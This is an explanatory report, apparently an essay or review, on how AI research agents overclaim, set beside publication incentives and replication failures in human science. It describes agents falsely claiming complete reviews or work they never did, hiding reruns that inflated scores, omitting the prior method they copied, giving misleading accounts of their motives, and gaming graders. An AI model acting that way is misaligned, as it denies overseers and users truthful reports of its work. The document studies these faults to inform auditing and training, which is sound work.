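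An auditor also has to check what the agent did and be wary of its explanations. In another experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna prepared a brief on immigration and public support for welfare. In its log, it described one round of regressions as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose one of six outcomes because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In repeat runs, the agent was 2.4 times as likely to pick this analysis when the result was at least as significant as the original. The list of regressions in the log was useful evidence, but the agent's description of its motives was misleading.

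### What an instruction reveals about a reward

These experiments changed only what the agent read or which data it received, whereas a training reward changes the model itself. But they show that the models can already find a significant result in almost any dataset and describe weak evidence as support. If a developer rewarded GPT-6-Luna for significant findings, nearly every attempt on a dataset with no effects would earn the reward, so training would have plenty of bad behavior to reinforce.

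The experiments can't show how strong a habit learned from a reward would be. Claude Code's 18 verdicts of support came from an explicit request, and a model trained to be helpful may comply without preferring positive findings. The effect disappeared when that request was removed. A learned habit would remain under neutral instructions and might survive a warning to be careful, and an auditor would find no sign of it in the prompt.

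Behavior under neutral instructions is better evidence about past training, but the results are mixed. Claude Code and Codex concluded that the data supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% and 15% of neutral runs, about the same as the human teams (8 of 72). So whatever rewards shaped these models had not created a strong general bias toward confirming a hypothesis. In SciIntegrity-Bench, however, the models kept producing synthetic data after the pressure to finish was removed, which suggests that training contributed to this behavior. Yang and colleagues blame training that never taught the models to refuse honestly. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't identify which part of training was responsible.

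A developer could test whether a new reward makes an agent less reliable by running the agent before and after training with that reward, using neutral instructions and datasets that contain no effects. A rise in significant findings would show that training had made the agent less reliable. Running the same test on a copy trained for just as long with a different reward would show whether the new reward was the cause.

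## Audits of automated research

Audits of finished work are the best evidence of how often agents overclaim in realistic projects. The auditors didn't vary the agents' rewards, so their results can't show directly whether a novelty reward causes overclaiming. The results can still narrow down the causes, because a novelty reward would encourage some faults more than others. It would give an agent a reason to call an old method new or a lucky result a discovery, but no obvious reason to claim that it read a file it never opened.

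### Work that never happened

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original papers, code and data, and no time limit. They also knew the rules of conduct in advance, for example that every number in their papers must trace to a log entry.

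An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times against conditions that the scientists had reviewed and edited. None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 broke at least one integrity rule.

| Fault | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
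| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results appear as computed ones | 2 |

A reward for striking results would most directly encourage misleading conclusions, but these were much less common than false accounts of what the agent had done. The numbers that contradicted the evidence might also have made results look better, but the counts don't show whether the errors were favorable or unfavorable.

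A single unmet integrity condition was enough to fail a paper. If papers had needed to satisfy only 90% of the conditions, 104 would still have failed. GPT-6 Astra had the best record, with 11 of its 15 papers meeting every condition, but it was also the judge and may have favored its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers, explains that the judge had to justify each verdict in writing and cite evidence, so others can check its decisions.

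Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes. Lee and colleagues read the working records behind 64 papers and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kernel types at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that used the program's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

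Agents also misreport much simpler work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which contains five file-review tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files all fit within the model's context window, and the agent is asked in the prompt to report how it scoped its review.

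The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the skipped files in another 27.5%. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

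Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers would at least know that someone had to look again.

These rates don't apply to all agent work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. But similar errors occur in coding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it categorized overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place, so they never reached the request it was supposed to update.

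### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

An agent can do all the work it describes and still overstate what it found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 try to invent a new training method for language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

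Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention its own.

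The transcripts showed that both models knew the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, so ignorance of statistics can't explain the reruns. Owen and Bye think reward hacking is the likely explanation, but leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently.

Agents can overstate negative results too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. One question was how to detect when new data fall outside what a certain kind of prediction model can handle. After its early detectors failed, the agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the agent's paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

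The same mistake was common in a much larger project, *A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, sharing a preprint server and chat rooms. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 552 abstracts reported null results, and 68% of these treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

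A weak test can't support the conclusion that there is no effect. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and a small experiment detects real effects only 30% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. A negative result lowers the probability only to about 16%. An agent that then reports no effect is probably right, but it was nearly as likely to be right before the experiment.

The agents in the society also founded a journal, which flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. That figure may be too high. In one test described by Maier, referees who saw only the text spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An agent facing such referees would have little reason to disclose a weakness.

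### Old methods presented as new

In Epoch AI's test, both models overstated the novelty of their work. Their write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect. The write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on, even though the models' reasoning referred to it.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had apparently memorised SDPO from its training data. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", built its method from a partial version of the technique and got the highest score of any model tested. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, so a reader who didn't know the original paper would have had no way to tell that the method was a partial copy.

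The task asked for a new method, which could have led the models to exaggerate novelty even if training had never rewarded exaggeration. They may also have had little real novelty to report. The company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access run experiments to improve a score. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked best all resembled ones in the literature.

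The agent society had a similar weakness. Two Gemini models compared 202 of its studies with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale and 0.30 lower for significance. The true novelty gap may be larger, because Bao and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate the novelty of AI-generated ideas. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigor and for matching claims to evidence. That advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

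A closer comparison in one field showed a much larger gap in novelty. The society's researchers compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (how models learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. But conferences select for novelty and the agents' studies weren't selected for it, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between agents and typical human researchers.

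### Misjudging what is worth publishing

A paper can be honest and still not be worth publishing. The two agents in the main experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 each for model use, plus GPU time. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every engineering problem without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 ("reject" and "strong reject").

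Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and, after early failures, settled for narrower claims. They abandoned their boldest targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budgets unused.

The agents also failed to use good advice. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft and revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more useful. The task gave them no option to stop without writing a paper, which may have encouraged this response. The same problems recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

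Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. But other evidence points the same way. Lee and colleagues found that in 34 of the 64 records they read, the agent identified a missed requirement but documented the failure or accepted a worse solution instead of trying to fix it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol detected that its method had missed a target and had performed worse than the baseline on three new materials, but still wrote up the results.

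*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a complete machine-learning paper, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, which required AI first authors. Acceptance at such a venue doesn't necessarily mean a paper is important. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who reviewed submissions to a conference of this kind, found them technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important" (Science News, *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*).

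Agents may fail to produce important results because they don't understand what they have found. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) gave seven agents 26 scientific puzzles, such as why ice shelves deform as they do. The agents ran experiments in simulators and other software, proposed a mechanism, and submitted an explanation and a program that made predictions. Two AI judges checked how many of 306 scientific insights the mechanisms could support.

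| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Problems on which the mechanism broke a basic scientific constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted nearly as well as the human scientists' mechanisms, but the agents' explanations supported far fewer insights. The agents had been told that insights would count, so a misunderstanding of the goal probably does not explain the gap. The test may explain part of it, because many of the questions drew on insights that human scientists had already published. The agents also had only four hours per run, whereas the human results were the field's progress so far.

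### Agents that corrected themselves

The agent society also provides the best evidence of scientific restraint. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in its first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. The agents reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the society's studies. They also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, and other agents reproduced every headline finding they tested by recalculating it from those files.

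The corrections are encouraging, but each one means an agent claimed something it later withdrew, and the count doesn't show how many mistaken claims went uncorrected. The figure of 20 in 62 also comes from the laboratory with the structured replication process, so it may reflect that process more than the behavior of agents in general.

Running or reading the code made agents much better critics. While an outage kept the journal's referees from working, its agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer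 statistically significant.

Criticism based only on the text was less reliable. One editor turned 276 referee comments into programs and ran them on the data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 comments that referees called major and 24 of the 120 they called minor. A developer who relied on text reviews would punish many sound papers and miss some fatal flaws.

Kirgis and colleagues also found restraint when they read the agents' code and logs. They found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting data or experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Seven of 11 collaborators had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Subagents (helper copies of the model) invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which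 had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught every case.

An agent can disclose everything it did and still have chosen its analysis badly. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact.

### Models rarely propose null results

Agents report many null results but rarely predict them. Bao and colleagues asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for scientific puzzles from recent preprints. A text classifier identified null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect, relationship or difference is absent. The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

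This finding comes from counting hypotheses rather than rating them, so it doesn't depend on the 6,749 scientists surveyed. It doesn't show that the models' hypotheses were false. But a bias toward expecting effects matters for a research agent, because it leads the agent to mostly test claims that publishers already prefer.

This habit of proposing few null hypotheses more likely comes from the scientific literature than from a novelty reward. Researchers publish positive findings more readily than null ones, so a model that learns to imitate papers learns to expect effects. A novelty reward could also produce the habit if judges found null hypotheses dull. But Bao and colleagues also tested base models, which have learned from text but have not yet had the later training that shapes a chatbot's behavior, and these did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than the finished models.

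### What a novelty reward could explain

A novelty reward would most naturally produce false claims of novelty. Inflated certainty is the next most plausible fault, because striking results often depend on ignoring noise. But the models Epoch AI tested were told to find something new and had a score to beat, and either could explain their behavior without any novelty reward in training.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in Epoch AI's test and in the repeat by Kirgis and colleagues. It hid the reruns that inflated its score in Epoch AI's test, but in the repeat it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues had told their agents to aim for a top conference, whose reviewers score originality, so a general demand for original work doesn't always make a model overclaim. The numerical target in Epoch AI's test may have mattered more. However, the two tests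 also used different research questions and involved very few runs, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

The leading alternative explanation for invented work is that training rewards the appearance of completion. Smyth and colleagues point out that a grader who sees only a convincing final report may prefer a false claim of complete work to an honest admission of a gap. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that claims a complete review and 0.6 to one that admits to skipping files. If the grader checks the logs for one report in ten and gives 0 for a false claim, lying scores 0.9 points on average. The grader would have to check more than 40% of reports for honesty to score higher.

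According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. It is unclear whether the change helped, because there is no comparison with the same models trained the old way.

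Training might also produce false reports without ever rewarding one. If the training tasks are so easy that a model always finishes them, a model that learns to do the work will behave the same as one that learns to report completion. The difference appears only when a later task is long or tedious enough to take real effort.

An OpenAI study of reward-seeking suggests how these explanations might fit together. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A model that has learned to look for what a grader rewards could claim that its file review is complete and that its research contest entry is novel. Rewarding novelty could then make agents overclaim it, but removing that reward would not remove their general habit of looking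 for what is rewarded.

Weak ability explains other faults better. Fable 5's faulty completion checker looks like a mistake, and so does an agent's belief that a weak test has ruled out an effect. Newer models also broke fewer rules in *Into the Unknown*, where Claude Opus 5 satisfied 59.5% of the integrity conditions and Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 90.4%. But on OverclaimBench, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones from the same family. Weak ability also can't explain why models left out reruns that they knew were misleading.

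Poor judgment about what to publish is the hardest fault to attribute to a novelty reward. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned bold ideas too quickly, and a reward for pursuing them might have helped. The agents did so on weak evidence, so the reward would need to favor strong tests as well as surprising answers.

The agent society came closest to changing an incentive. According to Maier, once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes another large community of agents, in which credit goes to the proposal, so a laboratory loses no credit for a negative result. That community's papers include negative results, a failed prediction and an open disagreement. Neither community had a matched group working under the old rules, so the credit rules may not have caused the candor.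 The first society ran controlled trials on a different incentive and found that when agents could see one another's scores, they crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

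## The record of human science: publication incentives, replication failures and reforms

For decades, journals have preferred new and striking results, and universities and funders have judged human scientists largely by what journals publish. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite a count in which the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became about 25 times as common in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. Much of the increase looks like overclaimed novelty, since scientists probably did not become 25 times as innovative. Separately, several large projects have tried to find out whether published findings hold up by repeating the studies with new data.

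### How often published findings replicate

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered each analysis in advance. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive finding. If all 97 findings had been true and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did.

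In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from these prestigious journals, with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen replicated, and the average effect across all 21 was about half its original size. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the original findings were true and that the true effects were about 71% as large as first reported. Two-thirds of 71% is just under half, so false findings and exaggerated true ones together explain the drop.

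The newest and largest project is SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals in fields from economics to education.

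| Project | Original findings | Replicated | Original effect (correlation) | Effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 in psychology | 36% | 0.40 (mean) | 0.20 |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | | About half the original |
| SCORE | 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences | 49% | 0.25 (median) | 0.10 |

These rates count a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The strictest required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. The most generous pooled the old and new data, so the original data counted as evidence that the result had replicated.

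A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered. A field where everything replicated would probably be testing only obvious ideas. The Open Science Collaboration warned against aiming for maximum reproducibility at the start of a line of research, since a healthy discipline will have many false starts. Tyner and colleagues conclude that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." A journal article almost never states the probability that its main finding is true, so readers can't tell a promising lead from an established result.

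### Did surprising findings replicate less often?

In psychology, more surprising findings were somewhat less likely to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration had the findings it tried to replicate rated for how surprising they were, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.24 with successful replication. This is roughly what one would see if 46% of the less surprising half had replicated and 26% of the more surprising half. Ratings of a finding's importance had little relation to whether it replicated.

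The strength of the original evidence mattered more than surprise. Replication succeeded for 20 of the 32 findings with an original *p*-value below 0.001, compared with 2 of the 11 with a *p*-value above 0.04. Surprise might also partly be a proxy for subfield. Social psychology findings replicated half as often as those in cognitive psychology (25% against 50%), and they may have been more surprising too. The project examined many such exploratory correlations, so the one between surprise and replication deserves some caution.

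Surprising findings can fail to replicate more often even without misconduct. If a journal applies the same significance test to likely and unlikely hypotheses, a larger share of its unlikely findings will be false, because fewer of those hypotheses were true to begin with. The link between surprise and failure does suggest that psychology journals were not demanding enough extra evidence for surprising claims.

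Camerer and colleagues found that other researchers' beliefs about which studies would replicate were strongly related to which ones did. The evidence from SCORE is less encouraging. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.23 between replicability and the predictions of people and machines, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47. If a payment rule used a panel's forecast as the baseline probability, the forecast would contain some information, but an agent could also earn a lot from the panel's mistakes.

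### Do unreliable papers earn more citations?

Hiring and promotion committees often judge scientists partly by their citation counts. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, the papers that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that had replicated, or about 16 more a year. Papers that experts had expected not to replicate also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may lower their standards when a result is interesting, but say their data can't test this explanation.

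The press release for *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more". In a 2024 blog post with the same title, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the true figure was 153 additional citations. He suggested reporting a ratio instead, such as 1.5 or 2 times as many. Gelman and Carol Ting, who had written to him about the paper, also objected to calling a study "nonreplicable" just because one replication missed a significance threshold.

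The gap depends on the sample as well. Arslan and Eleftheriadou (2019), in *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?*, analysed 99 papers from the psychology project alone. Papers that replicated had about 8% fewer citations than those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But the margin of error runs from about 34% fewer citations to 29% more, so the analysis can't rule out a substantial gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed only 21 papers. We can therefore be fairly confident that unreliable papers were not cited less, but less confident that they were cited more.

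Citations to papers that failed to replicate did not fall much after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations to these papers mentioned the failure. Three other studies measured the change in citations.

| Study | Sample | Change in citations after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* | 98 psychology articles | 5–9% fewer, not significantly different from zero |
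| Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* | 204 economics studies before matching | No evidence of a fall |
| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) | 228 psychology papers that failed | 14% fewer over 14 years, with the decline growing over time |

Retraction reduces citations far more. In studies of biomedical papers that Coupé and Reed review, it cut yearly citations by 65–69%. But journals retract papers only for serious errors or misconduct, and most unreliable findings don't meet that standard.

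Even under the largest estimate of the citation loss from a failed replication, an author keeps 86% of the citations the paper would otherwise have earned. In terms of the claiming threshold, the penalty *L* is then just a slightly smaller reward, so an author gains by announcing a finding however unlikely it is to be true. Checks are also rare. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological studies are ever replicated. A failed replication may hurt a scientist's reputation among close colleagues more than it hurts the citation count, but these studies didn't measure that.

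### How weak methods spread without cheating

These incentives work even if scientists don't calculate any of this. Smaldino and McElreath argue that research methods can spread as biological traits do. Laboratories differ in their methods, some methods lead to more publications, and successful laboratories train more of the students who later start their own. Over time, the methods that produce the most publications become common, even if every scientist is honest and none changes strategy.

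They tested this reasoning in a simulation. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, describe the steps:

1. A laboratory picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one that someone has already published.
2. It tests the hypothesis with power *W*. The laboratory's effort, *e*, lowers the rate of false positives but slows it down, so it tests fewer hypotheses.
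3. It earns credit for its publications, with more for a new positive finding than for a replication.
4. An old laboratory closes. A new one replaces it, copying the methods of a successful laboratory with small random changes.

In the simulation, the false-positive rate is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), where *W* is power and *e* is effort. With 80% power and the starting effort of 75, the rate is the customary 5%. If effort falls to 1 and power stays the same, the rate rises to 67%.

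Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true. A high-effort laboratory gets a positive result from 12.5% of its tests, and 64% of those results are true. For a laboratory with the lowest effort, the figures are 68% and 12%. The low-effort laboratory therefore publishes more than five times as many findings per test, and it also runs more tests, so its students soon outnumber those of other laboratories. In the simulation, effort fell steadily and the false-positive rate rose to 67%.

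Letting laboratories replicate one another's work slowed this decline but did not stop it. Kohrt rebuilt the simulation independently and found that a coding error had affected one of these results. The original program always used the starting value for a laboratory's tendency to replicate, not the laboratory's current value. In the corrected version, laboratories turned almost entirely to replication for a while, because quick replications earned more credit than careful original work. As effort fell further, careless original work earned even more credit, and replication declined again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* that the code was wrong and that their conclusions still held. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the mistake.

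A simulation shows only that the mechanism could work. For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over that period, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. This fits the theory, but habit or a shortage of money for larger studies could also explain it. Higginson and Munafò reached a similar conclusion with another model. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole*, they showed that research groups do best for themselves, though not for science, by spending most of their effort on new findings from studies with only 10–40% power.

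A developer who tests many versions of a research agent and keeps the one with the most positive findings is running much the same process. The selected agent could have poor methods even if it never learned to prefer them over good ones.

### Why scientists avoid bold projects

Many funders complain that scientists take too few risks, though one might expect the opposite if journals reward surprising findings. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, 2024) offers an explanation. Others can't easily observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky a project was. When a project yields nothing, they can't tell whether a bold idea failed or the scientist was lazy. A community that wants to motivate effort must therefore reward visible results more than failures, which makes risky projects unattractive.

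Suppose a safe project succeeds 90% of the time if the scientist works hard, and its result is worth 1 to society. A bold project succeeds 20% of the time, and its result is worth 10. The bold project is better for society, with an expected value of 2 against 0.9. But if every success earns the same credit, choosing the bold project cuts the scientist's chance of getting any credit from 90% to 20%.

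The community could pay more for bold successes. A scientist who cared only about average income would switch to the bold project once a bold success paid 4.5 times as much as a safe one. But most people need a steady income and value each additional dollar less than the one before. If the scientist's satisfaction grows with the square root of income, a bold success has to pay more than 20 times as much (4.5 squared) to make the switch worthwhile, although it is worth only 10 times as much to society. Even then, four out of five scientists who took the bold project would earn nothing.

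A flat salary would remove the danger, but also the reason to work hard. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that a planner who cared only about discoveries could pay enough to get scientists to do risky research, but that the scientists would be worse off. Scientists largely set their own rewards, through peer review and hiring, so they are unlikely to choose such a system.

Selection can produce the same caution without anyone making these calculations. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes simulations in which successful laboratories pass on either a cautious or a risk-taking style. One style always takes over eventually, and risk-taking wins more often when its successes earn more credit. The paper also points out that increasing that credit would require deciding which projects were really high-risk and high-reward, which is hard in practice.

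Some evidence suggests that human scientists are cautious. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) classified biomedical and chemical research by whether it stayed with familiar connections between ideas or made new ones. Scientists passed up most opportunities for high-risk, high-impact work, although they took more risks than they would have just to maximize citations. Rare, risky strategies were more common than usual among the most cited papers and the winners of 137 prizes. This doesn't mean that taking risks helped scientists on average, because those whose risks failed don't appear among the prizewinners.

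### Too many weak claims and too few bold projects

Both problems arise because scientists earn credit for countable positive results. A scientist can get more of these by choosing safe hypotheses that are likely to yield one, by running many small studies, and by analysing each study flexibly. The last two methods reduce the risk of having nothing to publish without making the choice of topic less risky.

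In another example with invented numbers, three laboratories spend the same budget in different ways. The first runs one large study of a hypothesis that has a 2% chance of being true, using a test with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The second runs ten small studies of hypotheses that each have a 10% chance of being true, with 30% power. The third does the same but tries several analyses of each dataset, which raises its power to 40% and its false-positive rate to 20%.

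| Use of the budget | Expected positive findings | Share of them that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One large study of a bold hypothesis | 0.07 | 28% |
| Ten small studies of ordinary hypotheses | 0.75 | 40% |
| Ten small studies, analysed flexibly | 2.2 | 18% |

A committee that counted publications would favor the third laboratory over the first by a factor of more than 30, and would end up with the least reliable findings and no bold hypotheses. A bonus for surprising results might not help, because the third laboratory could also earn it by describing its false positives as surprises.

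The timing of rewards makes this worse. Journals reward novelty once the results exist, but funders have to judge a proposal before then. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned medical research proposals to expert reviewers and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Scientists may therefore find it easier to publish a surprising result they came across in a small study than to get funding for the large study that a bold idea needs.

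Reviewers don't always penalize novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed no such preference. Lower scores for novel proposals could also be correct, if those proposals were less likely to succeed and no more valuable when they did. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, which shows how reviewers responded to novelty, doesn't establish which proposals deserved the money.

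### When journals should publish surprises

Journals may still be right to prefer surprising results. *Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy, 2022) assumes that journal space is scarce and that readers use findings to make decisions. Under those assumptions, a result that barely changes readers' beliefs will not change their decisions, so journals should publish the results that change beliefs the most.

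Suppose the effects of new teaching methods average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point on some test, and a study measures each effect with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best estimate of the true effect is then half the measured one. A measured effect of 0.2 raises that estimate from 0 to 0.1, and no school will act on it, but a measured effect of 3 raises it to 1.5, and schools might well adopt the method. If a journal has room for only one of these results, it should publish the larger one.

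The drawback is that published estimates will be too large on average. A replication of the second study would on average find an effect of about 1.5, half the original. Large declines like those in the replication projects can therefore occur even if everyone is honest. Readers who know the baseline can correct for this by halving the published figure, but a school that expects to gain the full 3 points will be misled. Frankel and Kasy note that standard statistical inference remains valid only if publication does not depend on the findings at all. They also show that precise null results can deserve publication when future studies will build on them.

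This is a good argument for telling people about surprising results first, but a weaker one for rewarding authors for surprise. The basic argument assumes that rewards don't affect what authors find. Once authors know which results journal editors prefer, they can search for analyses that produce them, and halving the reported effect no longer corrects for the exaggeration. A laboratory could use a research agent's surprising results to decide what to read or replicate next, but base the agent's reward on something else.

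### What happened when the rewards changed

A journal accepts a Registered Report before the results exist, on condition that the authors follow the plan reviewers approved. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

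A 96% rate of positive results is too high to be a fair record of what scientists tested. If tests have 80% power, only 80% of them will be positive even if every hypothesis is true. With the same power and a 5% false-positive rate, 44% of tests would be positive if about half the hypotheses were true.

Scientists chose whether to use the format, so it does not account for all of the difference. A scientist who expects a null result has the most to gain from guaranteed publication. More than half of these early Registered Reports were replications, which are rare in the ordinary literature, and people may choose to replicate findings they already doubt. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the ordinary literature leaves out negative results, but weaker evidence about how much the format changes a given scientist's behavior.

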